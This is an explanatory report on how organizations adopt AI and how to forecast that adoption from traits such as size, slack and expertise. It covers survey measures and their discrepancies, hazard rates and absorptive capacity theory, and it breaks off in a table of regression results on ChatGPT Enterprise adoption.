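# Forecasting how fast organizations adopt AI from their form, slack and expertise

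## What counts as adopting AI, and how is its speed measured?

New technologies reach organizations unevenly. One hospital may start using a new system within months of its release while a similar hospital waits ten years. Economists call the spread of a technology through such decisions diffusion. Businesses have used artificial intelligence (AI) in the form of software that learns from data for decades, but adoption sped up after late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. Programs that learn from examples to produce text, images or computer code are called generative AI.

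To test whether traits such as an organization's size, age or staff expertise predict how soon it will start using AI, forecasters first have to define what counts as starting. The definition matters a great deal. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares two US estimates for the last weeks of 2025. One estimate was that 18% of firms had adopted AI, and the other was that firms employing 78% of the labor force had adopted it.

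### Access, adoption and depth of use

An organization has access to AI when its people can use it. Adoption is the organization's first regular use of AI in its work. Depth of use is how many functions, workers and tasks an adopting organization uses AI for, and how intensively. For example, a 40-person accounting firm has access if its email program includes an AI button that drafts replies. It adopts AI when its staff start using it to check invoices every week. Its depth of use depends on whether two clerks or the whole office do this, and on what other tasks they use AI for.

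Surveyors rarely record an organization's first regular use of AI. They ask whether it uses AI now, or used it in the last two weeks, so a published "adoption rate" is the share of organizations currently using AI. It leaves out those that tried AI and gave it up.

The depth of AI use varies far more than adoption does. The trade news site TechInformed (2026) reported figures from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment. Median AI spending was $7,401 per employee per month among the top 1% of adopters and $12 at the median adopter, yet all these firms count equally in an adoption rate. Using other evidence, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly describe adoption as growing rapidly while most firms use AI lightly or not at all, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*.

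### The S-curve, the hazard rate and the weights

Adoption speed can mean how soon an organization adopts after a technology becomes available, or how fast the adopting share of a group rises. Over time that share usually traces an S: slow at first, steep in the middle, flat near the top. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the odds of adoption (adopters divided by non-adopters) grow by the same factor every year. If *s* is the adopting share after *t* years, *s₀* the share at the start and *k* the yearly factor, then

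*s* / (1 − *s*) = *kᵗ* × *s₀* / (1 − *s₀*).

If one of 100 organizations has adopted AI and the ratio of adopters to non-adopters triples each year, the yearly number of adopters is 1, 3, 8, 21, 45, 71, 88 and 96.

Contagion can produce this shape because each new adopter gives its neighbours another example to learn from, until few are left to adopt. Differences in cost can also produce it. If each organization adopts once the technology becomes cheap or good enough for its circumstances, and most organizations sit near the middle of the range, then a steady fall in price brings in a few organizations, then many, then the few that remain. Organizational traits matter most directly in the cost explanation, because they help determine where in the range each organization sits.

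Early counts are little help in predicting where the curve will flatten. Suppose only 40 of the 100 organizations will ever have a use for the technology, and the odds of adoption within that 40 triple each year. After two years, between 7 and 8 organizations have adopted it, almost the same as if all 100 could use it. After four years, the count is 27 instead of 45.

The hazard rate is the chance that an organization that has not yet adopted AI does so in the next period. If 20 of 100 organizations use AI in January, and 8 of the remaining 80 start during the year, the hazard rate is 8/80, or 10% a year. The adopting share rises from 20% to 28%, an increase of 8 percentage points, or 40%. The hazard rate and the share's growth rate can move in opposite directions. On the logistic curve above, the share nearly triples as the count goes from 3 to 8, but the hazard rate is under 6%. When the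 count later goes from 71 to 88, the share grows by only about a quarter, and the hazard rate is close to 60%.

Hazards are useful for studying traits because they can be converted into waiting times. Suppose organizations with their own data staff have a constant hazard of adopting AI of 20% a year, and those without have 10%. Half of the first group adopt in about three years, and half of the second in between six and seven. The results of a one-off survey would depend on when it was done. After three years, 49% of organizations with data staff and 27% of those without would have adopted, and after ten years, 89% and 65%. The ratio between the groups would shrink, so the trait would seem to matter less even though its effect on the hazard had not changed.

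Adoption rates also depend on how firms are weighted. A firm-weighted rate counts every firm once, while an employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers. In an economy of nine firms with 10 workers each and one with 910, the firm-weighted rate is 10% and the employment-weighted rate is 91% if only the big firm uses AI. If only three small firms use it, the rates are 30% and 3%. An employment-weighted rate is not the share of workers who use AI, because if the big firm uses AI, all 910 of its workers count even if only two of them use it. Employment in the United States is also concentrated in large firms. By Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and 56.2% of employment.

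### Why the published rates disagree

The official American count comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the sample is about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees, split into six panels that each report every 12 weeks for a year. The survey asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks. Using answers from November 2025 to January 2026, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Kent Applied, a consultancy that republishes the series as it comes out, reported in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* that the national rate had reached 24.6% by early October 2026.

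Executives report much higher adoption. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to survey senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, also between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms were using AI, most often to generate text, create visual content or process data with machine learning. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

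*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the British government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, is based on telephone interviews with a representative sample of 3,503 UK businesses between January and April 2026. It reports adoption (the proportion of businesses using AI) separately from depth (frequency of use, the share of staff involved and spending).

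Ramp measures AI adoption from payment data rather than a survey. Its index is the share of businesses on its platform that paid an AI provider during the month. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports a figure of 55.9% for September 2026, covering more than 85,000 businesses.

| Source | Period | Who answered | What counted as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues, from BTOS | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | One respondent per US employer business | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% of firms; 32% employment-weighted |
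| Kent Applied, from BTOS | Sept 21 to Oct 4, 2026 | The same | The same | 24.6% of firms |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | Senior executives in four countries | Current use of AI technologies by the firm | 69% |
| Benaich, from Ramp | Sept 2026 | Nobody; payment records | Any payment for an AI product or service that month | 55.9% |

Allen thinks such gaps come mostly from who is in the sample and what the rate counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees provide nine in ten BTOS responses, but fewer than four in ten responses to the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Atlanta Fed executive panel that produced the 78% figure. That figure is also weighted by employment, so larger firms count for more.

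That explanation now seems to account for too little of the gap. Weighting by employment raises the BTOS rate from 18% to 32%, which covers 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. A different mix of firm sizes could not close the rest of the gap, because an average cannot exceed the rate in its highest size class. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts that rate at 37%, for firms with 250 or more employees.

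Most of the difference must therefore come from the question, the person who answers it, or the kind of firm that agrees to take part. Allen suggests explanations for the first two. People who fill in the BTOS may think it asks about substantial use, whereas an executive may count any use at all. In late 2025, some 10 to 11% of BTOS respondents did not know whether their business used AI. Senior leaders may feel pressure to report that theirs does. Bonney and colleagues had responses from about 117,000 businesses in the survey's AI supplement, a response rate of around 10%. Even a sample that large can be biased if AI users are more or less likely than non-users to respond.

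Ramp's figure has errors in both directions. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the index omits free tools and AI features inside other software, which lowers the rate. Unused subscriptions raise it. The businesses are also all Ramp customers, and firms that buy modern spending software are probably more willing than average to buy other new software. Surveys of corporate managers report even higher rates. Benaich cites the consultancy McKinsey's 2026 survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use somewhere in their organization, and more than a third of them worked at companies with revenue above $1 billion.

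The two sources also differ on the speed of adoption. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) put its index at 46.6% for December 2025. By September 2026 the index had grown by 20%, while the BTOS rate had grown by 34%, from 17.7% to 23.8%. Measured by relative growth, adoption was faster among the BTOS businesses. But among businesses that had not yet adopted AI, about 17% of Ramp's did so over those nine months, compared with about 7% in the BTOS. These are net rates, because organizations that stop using AI cancel out some that start.

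The two series have diverged more clearly in recent months. Ramp's index was 56% in July 2026, according to TechInformed, and had not risen by September, while the BTOS rate rose almost three points between late July and early October. Ramp's newest monthly update, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), reports that AI spending rose 1.65% in October to a new peak. Spending depends on how heavily adopters use AI as well as how many there are, so it can rise without any new adopters.

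### The break in the Census series

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". The share that had rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). On November 17, 2025, the Bureau began asking a broader question, whether businesses used AI in any business function, and the share was about 18%.

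The Bureau had good reason to change the wording. Ramp, a persistent critic of the old question, quotes the Bureau's account of test interviews in which some respondents thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others answered no, then later in the interview described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Ramp's lead economist welcomed the new wording, but also reported that a Census economist had opposed it because the Bureau could no longer track growth from 2023 onward. The new question measures adoption better, but there are no earlier responses to compare with its results. A government shutdown also halted collection from October 1 to November 13, 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, so there are no data from the weeks just before the switch.

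Joining the two series would show a surge that never happened. The rate rose 3.9 points in the old series' final year, by Allen's calculation. The first reading under the new wording was 17.3%, roughly eight points above the last readings under the old wording, taken about two months earlier. A single correction factor would not fix this, because the jump was 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. The spliced data would make manufacturers appear to have suddenly started catching up.

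The pace is easier to read within the new series. The rate rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% by October 4, 2026, a net hazard of about 9% in under eleven months.

*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that the wording changed again on October 19, 2026. To comply with an executive order, the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the former name was AI. It also replaced the examples in the question. Kent Applied lists two readings since: 24.2% for the period to October 18 and 25.0% for the period to November 1. Both are close to the 24.6% before the change, so the new wording seems to have had little effect, though two readings are too few to tell a small effect from noise.

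### Firms, functions and tasks

The November 2025 change came with a supplement of questions, which Bonney and colleagues used in their study. They measured whether a firm uses AI at all, which business functions it uses AI in, and which tasks its workers use AI for.

The top layer is the 18% of firms mentioned earlier, and 22% expected to use AI within six months. Rates were far higher among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

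In the middle layer, use is narrow. In early 2026, 57% of American adopters used AI in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the supplement covers. Sales and marketing led, at 52% of adopters, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and information technology at 41%. Production, distribution and sourcing came last. The typical adopter used AI for a small part of its office work and not for its physical operations.

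AI use is similarly narrow at the level of tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that the most common use of generative AI was writing or editing, at 85%, followed by information search at 50% and document analysis at 47%. About 65% of firms used AI for three tasks or fewer, and two thirds used it solely to help workers with tasks they already did. Among firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. Employment fell because of AI in 2% of firms.

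Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, which account for 41% of employment. Only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function, so at least five firms in every hundred have workers who use AI although the firm reports no use of its own. The true figure is higher because some firms use AI in a business function, perhaps in software that sets prices automatically, while no worker uses it for a task. AI thus enters some organizations through a decision at the top and others through the habits of staff. This matters for forecasting because budgets and management probably affect decisions at the top much more than they affect whether a clerk opens a free chatbot.

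Even the 23% is probably too low. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals, about 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work in November 2025, according to Allen. The firms with at least one such worker must employ well over 41% of the workforce, because they also employ many people who don't use it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same survey, calls adoption "widespread but shallow": within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. Part of the mismatch may come from differences in coverage and in the period each survey asks about, but the main cause is more likely that the person who answers for a firm doesn't know about all the AI use in it.

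Bonney and colleagues also found that firms with deeper AI use, meaning those that used it in more functions and tasks and invested more in related changes, reported better commercial performance. Use in more functions and greater investment were both associated with employment decreases, but use in more worker tasks was not, once the researchers accounted for the other two. These are correlations from a single period, and the performance result could run in either direction, because a firm that is doing well has more money and staff time to try AI.

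### Which measure for which forecast

The BTOS is the right base for forecasting what share of American businesses will use AI by some date, because it is firm-weighted and has a series that starts in November 2025. Its weakness is that its count is conservative, so a forecast should specify the survey and its wording as part of the prediction. Otherwise, "Half of US firms will use AI by 2028" can't be clearly judged true or false, since half of them already do by Ramp's measure.

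Forecasts about jobs or wages need a measure of adoption that counts workers. Allen recommends the worker survey for measuring the share of people who use generative AI in their jobs, and treats the employment-weighted figure from executives as an upper bound on how many have access to AI at work. The employment-weighted BTOS rate combines employers' reports with a count of workers to give the share of workers whose employer reports using AI. Forecasters can follow it over time in a large sample.

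Forecasts of AI companies' revenue depend on depth of adoption, especially among the heaviest users. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the share of businesses paying for AI was still rising, though more slowly, while median monthly spending per employee among the top 1% of firms fell 9.7%, from $7,976 to $7,205. The adoption rate alone would not have shown this fall, though August holidays and price cuts may account for much of it.

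Predicting which organizations will adopt first requires hazard rates, and estimating those requires following the same organizations until they adopt. The BTOS keeps a business for only a year, so for longer spans researchers mostly have to compare adoption rates between groups at one moment. These comparisons are most reliable when the rates come from the same survey, with the same question wording, in the same months. Comparing large firms' rate in the executive survey with small firms' rate in the BTOS would show a gap of dozens of percentage points even if size made no difference.

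## Why would what an organization already knows affect how fast it adopts?

According to the theory of absorptive capacity, people who already know something about a technology learn its next version more easily. This could explain why organizations with their own data staff might adopt AI sooner, though they might also do so simply because they are bigger or richer. Absorptive capacity is an organization's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. A print shop can fail at any of these steps: its owner may not notice that AI could price jobs, may notice but not understand what the software needs, or may understand it but be unable to connect it to the shop's ordering system.

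The theory comes from two papers by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal. *Innovation and Learning* (1989) argued that firms do research both to invent things and to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) extended the argument to how organizations learn in general and adopt new technologies.

### From individuals to organizations

People remember new facts by linking them to things they already know, so learning gets easier as knowledge builds up. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study in which students learning the programming language LISP did much better if they had already learned another language, Pascal, partly because they understood the underlying concepts. But learners who stop practising one type of problem before they have mastered it carry little over to the next. If that holds for AI, an hour's training for all staff would add little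 to an organization's absorptive capacity.

An organization's capacity depends both on what its employees know and on whether knowledge reaches the people who can use it. Some organizations rely on a gatekeeper, an employee who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues. This works only if the colleagues know enough to understand the translation. It works less well when a technology is changing fast and nobody can predict which department will need a new idea. In that case, Cohen and Levinthal argue, more employees should have direct contact with the outside world.

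They also see a trade-off between shared and varied knowledge. Colleagues with no shared knowledge can't explain things to each other, but a team whose members all know the same things has less knowledge to relate a new idea to. At the extreme, a team with its own specialized language may reject any idea from outside.

Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm can't quickly gain absorptive capacity by hiring experts, because much of the necessary knowledge is about the firm itself. A machine-learning engineer who joins an insurer knows how to train a model, but not why the claims department records the same injury under three different codes. Cohen and Levinthal cite earlier research that found new technical staff took a long time to become integrated, particularly those who worked on products and processes.

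### The model

Cohen and Levinthal turned the argument into an equation in 1989. A firm's stock of useful technical knowledge, *z*, is

*z* = *M* + *g*(*θS* + *T*).

Here *M* is the firm's own research, *S* is its rivals' research, *θ* is the share of their research that spills over to other firms, and *T* is public knowledge, such as the findings of university laboratories. The firm can absorb a fraction *g* of outside knowledge, where *g* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with *M*. The firm's own research therefore adds to its knowledge directly and also lets it absorb more outside knowledge.

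Suppose two firms can each draw on 100 units of outside knowledge, *θS* + *T*. Firm A has done 10 units of research and can absorb a tenth of that knowledge, so its total is 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20. Firm B has done 20 units and can absorb half, so its total is 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 70. B did 10 more units of research than A and has 50 more units of knowledge, 40 of which came from outside. In general, one more unit of research adds 1 + *g*′(*M*) × (*θS* + *T*) units of knowledge, where *g*′(*M*) is how much that unit raises the absorbed fraction. Between A and B, the fraction rises by an average of 0.04 per unit, so each unit of research adds 1 + 0.04 × 100 = 5 units of knowledge on average.

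How much B's head start matters depends on how hard the outside knowledge is to learn:

| Outside knowledge | Fraction A absorbs | Fraction B absorbs | A's total | B's total | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can use it | 1 | 1 | 110 | 120 | 10 |
| Hard, but experience helps | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Neither firm can use it | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Prior knowledge matters most in the middle row. *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) proves this for a more general model, showing that an organization's own research brings no extra benefit through absorption when outside knowledge is either effortless or impossible to absorb. The 1989 version assumes that the extra benefit keeps growing as learning gets harder. Leahy and Neary find that plausible when learning is fairly easy but not when it is close to impossible.

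They also object that in the 1989 model, the fraction of outside knowledge a firm absorbs doesn't depend on how much there is. This matters when a technology is advancing quickly. If outside knowledge doubles to 200 and the fractions stay at 0.1 and 0.5, A's total rises to 30 and B's to 120, and B's lead grows from 50 to 90. But if each firm's staff can study only a fixed amount, both fractions halve and the lead stays at 50. Fast progress widens the gap between organizations only if the better-informed ones can absorb more as outside knowledge grows.

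Cohen and Levinthal wrote the equation for firms that do research, but most organizations that might adopt AI do none. The equation still applies if *M* stands for experience with related technology, *S* for what other organizations have learned by using AI, and *T* for manuals and courses. Rho, Fabrizi and Lippert (2021) also interpret the model broadly in *Employee characteristics, absorptive capacity and innovation*, counting knowledge that firms gain from activities such as industry workshops.

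The equation does not include an adoption date, but the cost explanation of the S-curve links knowledge to the timing of adoption. Organizations with more usable knowledge expect lower learning costs and fewer failed projects, so the technology becomes worth adopting sooner for them.

### Do firms invest in order to learn?

Nobody can observe absorptive capacity directly, so Cohen and Levinthal tested one of its implications. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where outside knowledge is harder to learn. They used US Federal Trade Commission data on research spending from 1975 to 1977 for 1,719 business units in 318 firms. They combined these data with a survey in which research lab managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant 11 fields of science were to technical progress in their industry.

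They assumed that firms find basic sciences such as physics harder to use than applied ones such as metallurgy, because applied researchers work on problems closer to the firms' own. In one of their estimates, each extra point of relevance went with an increase in research spending of about 0.19% of sales for a basic science, and a decrease of 0.08% of sales for an applied one. Similarly, the link between research spending and the importance of outside knowledge was strongest for universities, then government laboratories, then suppliers of materials, and weakest for suppliers of equipment, whose knowledge is closest to ready for use.

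Computer science didn't fit the pattern, because it counted as an applied field but its link with research spending was similar to that of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that the field was moving so fast that firms had to do more research to keep up. The explanation is reasonable, but they gave it after seeing the result.

This is fairly good evidence that manufacturers spend money to be able to learn. It is much weaker evidence about adoption speed, because the study measured research budgets rather than adoption dates. The study also compared industries where learning was easier or harder, whereas a forecaster needs to compare organizations within an industry.

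### Lockout

Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again take in new knowledge there, however valuable it becomes. They call this lockout. It happens partly because the firm no longer understands the signs that the technology has improved, so its low opinion of the technology doesn't change. Catching up also gets more expensive the longer the firm waits, because knowledge builds on earlier knowledge.

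Suppose firm A could become like firm B by doing 10 more units of research, at a cost equal to 20 units of knowledge. With 100 units of knowledge outside the firm, A would gain 50 and should go ahead. But A has not followed the field and believes there are only 10 units outside. It calculates that its total would rise from 11 to 25, a gain of 14, which is less than the cost, so it declines and doesn't find out that the true figure was 100. A firm therefore needs some absorptive capacity already to judge what more of it would be worth.

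A's decision is sensible given what it believes, and Cohen and Levinthal stress that behavior that looks stubborn in hindsight may have been rational. They add that expertise affects ambition. Firms that understand a technology set their goals by what it makes possible, while others look for new methods only after profits or market share have fallen. Each habit tends to sustain itself. Their examples of the damage come from manufacturing, where several calculator makers left the industry when electronic devices replaced electromechanical ones.

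Starting behind can also be an advantage. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel (2015) discuss how a country that starts far behind can grow faster, because it makes a bigger jump each time it catches up. But they conclude that countries with very little absorptive capacity may fall further behind, because they can't use new outside knowledge. Similarly, an organization that adopts AI late skips the early versions and buys a better and often cheaper product, but one that never adopts doesn't get this advantage.

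Whether an organization is slow or locked out matters a lot for forecasts. A slow organization has a lower hazard rate but still adopts eventually, while a locked-out one has a hazard rate close to zero, so the S-curve flattens at a lower level. Adoption data alone can't easily separate the two. The hazard rate also falls when the remaining organizations have no use for the technology, and surveys can't distinguish these organizations from ones that would benefit but don't realize it.

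Complete lockout seems unlikely with AI. A manager who last looked at machine learning in 2015 can open a chatbot and see within minutes that the technology has changed, which removes much of the ignorance that kept firm A from investing. Lockout is more plausible for judgments that a short trial can't settle, such as whether AI could take over most of the work in a claims department.

### Knowledge barriers and service bureaus

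In 1992, the American sociologist Paul Attewell applied a similar idea to the adoption of business computers. Learning to run a computer is much harder than hearing that computers exist, and much of that learning has to happen on the spot. Explanations based on contagion tend to overlook this and assume that organizations adopt a technology once they hear about it from others. *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations* (Fichman and Kemerer, 1997) summarizes the argument that many organizations will put off adopting a complex technology until these "knowledge barriers" are low enough.

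Suppliers can make a technology easier to adopt without teaching their customers much about it. In the early decades of business computing in the United States, a company could send its payroll records to a service bureau, a firm that owned a computer and sent back the finished results. The customer had to know how to prepare the records, but not how to program. The bureau had to learn only once how to do payroll by computer, and it spread the cost over many clients. Companies typically bought computing as a service at first and brought it in-house later, once machines became simpler and more people knew how to use them.

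So the bureau's customers had adopted computing before they understood it. Expertise would therefore have been a poor predictor of which companies first used a computer, though a better one of which first ran their own. The same may be true of organizations that rent AI over the internet from the companies that build it.

The barriers account also gives forecasters a reason to watch suppliers. In the absorptive capacity model, an organization adopts faster by learning more, but in the barriers account it can adopt sooner without learning more because suppliers have made the technology easier to use. If a survey found small differences in adoption between expert and inexpert organizations, it could therefore mean that expertise never mattered, or that suppliers had already done most of the learning.

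### Two tests on earlier innovations

Fichman and Kemerer asked which organizations adopt a technology while the barriers are still high, rather than waiting for them to fall. They studied object-oriented programming, which builds software from self-contained units that combine data with the operations performed on it. It made a good test because it was a demanding change for programmers trained in older methods.

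Researchers studying 608 information technology organizations expected them to adopt new programming languages sooner if they had more related knowledge, more varied technical knowledge and activities, or more software development over which to spread the cost of learning. For example, if retraining costs $100,000 in courses and lost time whatever the size of the team, it costs $500 per programmer in a team of 200 and $20,000 in a team of five. All three traits were associated with a greater tendency to start using the new languages and keep using them.

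This is closer to what a forecaster needs than the study of research budgets, because it concerns the uptake of a particular technology by the organizations that would use it. The result suggests that breadth of knowledge matters as well as expertise in the technology itself, as the theory predicts. But all the organizations had software staff, so the study can't show how much difference it makes to have any technical staff, which is what matters for a dental practice or a building firm thinking about AI. The association also doesn't show that knowledge came first, since an organization that intends to adopt a new method may hire people who know it.

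In a 1991 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of earlier studies, Fariborz Damanpour covered a much wider range of innovations. He tested 13 traits for a link to how innovative an organization is and found statistically significant links for 10, including technical knowledge, organizational slack (resources beyond what current operations need), specialization, managers' attitudes to change, and communication within the organization and with outsiders. Centralized organizations, where a few people at the top make most decisions, tended to innovate less.

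Damanpour's results show that the link between technical knowledge and innovation isn't limited to programmers. They are less useful for predicting when an organization will adopt something, because studies of this kind usually count how many innovations an organization has adopted, and it can adopt many without adopting any of them early. Organizations with more specialists are also often larger, richer and better connected, so the correlations for these traits can't be added up as if each trait were an independent advantage.

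### Problems with the concept

The usual measure of absorptive capacity, research spending divided by sales, is crude. Even among the manufacturers in Cohen and Levinthal's sample, about 24% did no research in at least one of the three years studied. Most law firms, shops and schools have no research budget, so a law firm with a team of data analysts would score zero, the same as one that still keeps its files on paper. Cohen and Levinthal recognized that absorptive capacity also comes from production experience and training, neither of which appears in the research budget.

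Researchers have tried many alternative measures. In their review *Absorptive Capacity*, Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003) note that the choice often depends on what data are available. One study they describe used citations to count the scientific communities a biotechnology firm took part in. Another, of computer modem makers, used research intensity and found that new products performed better as it rose, but only up to a point, after which their performance declined. If that pattern is common, a forecast that raises predicted adoption speed by the same amount for every extra unit of expertise will overrate the most expert organizations.

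A better measure might look directly at what firms do to learn. Rho and colleagues used New Zealand business survey data on where firms got information and whom they cooperated with, including customers, suppliers and universities. They estimated how well each firm could learn in response to its market and to science. Firms with more skilled workers, more staff with international experience or a history of research scored higher. After accounting for these scores, they found no separate link between past research spending and whether a firm was innovating now. That fits the idea that research helps firms partly by making them better at learning.

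But the study also illustrates a deeper problem, circularity. Rho and colleagues used their scores to predict whether firms would innovate, but the statistical model that produced the scores already counted four kinds of innovation as signs of absorptive capacity, so some of the link was built in. The danger is greater in everyday use of the term. If an analyst infers that a bank has high absorptive capacity from its early adoption of AI, the analyst can't then use that capacity to explain the early adoption. Pedota (2026), in *Minds and machines*, notes that scholars have often criticized the concept as opaque and reified, or treated as a thing when it is an abstraction.

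Forecasters can avoid this by measuring concrete traits before the technology arrives, such as how many programmers an organization employed in 2019 or whether it kept its customer records in a database. The measurement also has to come before any plan to adopt. A hospital that hires three data scientists in January and starts using AI in June may have hired them because it had already decided to use AI.

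Taking in knowledge and using it are also different abilities. Shaker Zahra and Gerard George proposed in 2002 that researchers treat them separately. As Pedota explains, potential absorptive capacity is the ability to acquire and assimilate knowledge, while realized absorptive capacity is the ability to transform it and put it to use. A hospital might send staff to AI conferences every year and write excellent briefings on what they learned, but never change how it books appointments. It would have high potential capacity but low realized capacity. Later scholars have questioned whether the steps happen in such a neat order, but the distinction is useful for forecasting because the number of experts an organization has mostly measures its potential capacity, while depth of use depends more on realized capacity.

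Existing knowledge can also slow adoption. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a firm that keeps practising the same activities gets better at them but may lose the varied background it needs to learn something new. They also mention the "competency trap", in which an organization does well enough with an inferior method that it never gets enough practice with a better one. An insurer with a large team maintaining hand-written pricing rules has plenty of technical knowledge, but that knowledge may be a reason to keep the rules. The relevant trait is therefore knowledge close to the new technology, which a count of technical staff can miss.

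### What the theory predicts for AI

The theory leads to opposite predictions about AI depending on how an organization uses it. Cohen and Levinthal expected technologies that come fully built into equipment to spread faster than those that demand expertise from their users, citing "user friendly" computers as an example. Many AI tools fit that description, since the user types a request in ordinary language and the tool is often part of software the organization already has. That puts them near the top row of the table, where both firms can use nearly everything and B's total is only 9% above A's. In-house expertise should then do little to predict which organizations adopt AI, and any early difference should fade as the tools improve.

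A temporary difference would have a precedent in personal computers. According to Cohen and Levinthal, they at first spread faster among people and firms with experience of larger computers. Their makers had designed them for people without such experience, so even easy tools may reach experts first.

Redesigning work around AI requires more. If an accounting firm wants AI to check every invoice against the contract and enter the payment in its books, it needs records in a consistent format and software that can exchange data. It must also decide who answers for mistakes, and employ someone who can spot them. Pedota describes similar requirements, based on earlier research and interviews at eight firms. Firms need to know how to adjust AI systems, interpret their output, coordinate departments, and collect and prepare data. Because all eight firms had made AI central to their business, the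 interviews can't show how firms without this knowledge fare. But if the requirements are right, redesign belongs in the middle row, where B has three and a half times as much usable knowledge as A. Expertise should then strongly predict how deeply firms use AI, and the difference between firms should last.

Both predictions can be true of the same two organizations. A law firm with data staff and one without might start using a chatbot in the same month, but five years later only the first might have rebuilt its document review around AI. Anyone who looked only at adoption rates would conclude that expertise made no difference.

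The two kinds of use are also connected, because people learn by using a technology. An organization that starts with simple tasks finds out where AI makes mistakes and which of its own records are too messy to use, and this makes the next step easier. Small differences in when organizations adopt AI could therefore grow into large differences in how deeply they use it. But those differences could stay small if staff use a chatbot to polish emails for years and learn nothing that would help them redesign a process.

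A theory that can predict either a weak effect or a strong one is testable only if forecasters rate how hard each use of AI is to learn before they see who adopts it. Otherwise, it could explain any result. Cohen and Levinthal say outside knowledge is harder to absorb when it is complex, isn't aimed at the firm's particular needs, builds on earlier findings, changes quickly, or hasn't been written down clearly. General-purpose AI has several of these features, even though its tools are easy to start using. Forecasters would rate drafting a letter with a chatbot as easy and automating insurance claims as hard, because much of the knowledge needed to automate claims is in the heads of the people who handle them.

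Such ratings would make the theory testable. If in-house expertise predicted the adoption of AI for drafting letters as strongly as for automating claims, its effect would probably not come from making AI easier to learn. More likely, organizations with expertise also tend to have something else that speeds adoption, such as money, size or a line of business in which AI is unusually useful.

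## Do in-house expertise and earlier investment predict AI adoption?

US public companies that had invested more in research, overhead or software by 2021 were more likely to buy the corporate version of ChatGPT in 2024 and 2025. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found this in *How Organizations Use AI* by matching OpenAI's customer records to the companies' financial accounts. Outside technology and research-heavy industries, only the link with research is statistically significant.

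### Investment before ChatGPT

ChatGPT Enterprise is a version of ChatGPT that an organization buys and manages centrally for its staff. Chatterji and colleagues looked for its customers in Compustat, a database of companies' financial reports, and compared 417 adopting companies with 11,784 others. A company counts as an adopter in this study only if it opened a ChatGPT Enterprise account, so one whose entire staff uses Microsoft's Copilot counts as a non-adopter.

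The adopters were much larger than the other companies. In 2024 their median workforce was 2,934, compared with 424, and their median research budget was $113 million, compared with $10 million. Big companies spend more on almost everything, so these figures alone can't show whether research spending matters apart from company size.

To separate the two, the researchers used regressions, which estimate how the chance of adoption changes with one trait while others stay the same. They held constant each company's headcount, its revenue, assets and physical capital per employee, its broad industry and the year. The outcome was whether a company first adopted ChatGPT Enterprise in a given fiscal year, so the estimated chance is close to a yearly hazard rate.

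They measured earlier investment as a stock, which is what remains of past spending after it loses some of its value each year. They assumed that research loses 15% of its value a year and overhead 20%. A company that always spends $10,000 per employee on research would have a stock of about $67,000 per employee, because at that level the yearly loss equals the yearly spending. For software, they used the value on the company's balance sheet. All the stocks date from fiscal year 2021, before ChatGPT came out, so companies can't have built them up to use it.

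Overhead here means selling, general and administrative expenses (SG&A), which cover most costs of running a company other than making its products. Economists use SG&A as a rough measure of investment in procedures, training and management systems.

Each coefficient is the increase in the chance of adoption when the natural logarithm of the stock per employee rises by one. Doubling a stock raises its logarithm by about 0.69, so a coefficient of 0.020 means that a company with twice the overhead stock per employee was 1.4 percentage points (0.69 × 0.020) more likely to adopt in a given year.

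| Stock per employee in 2021 | Coefficient, all companies | Effect of doubling | Coefficient without technology and research-heavy sectors | Effect of doubling | Still statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
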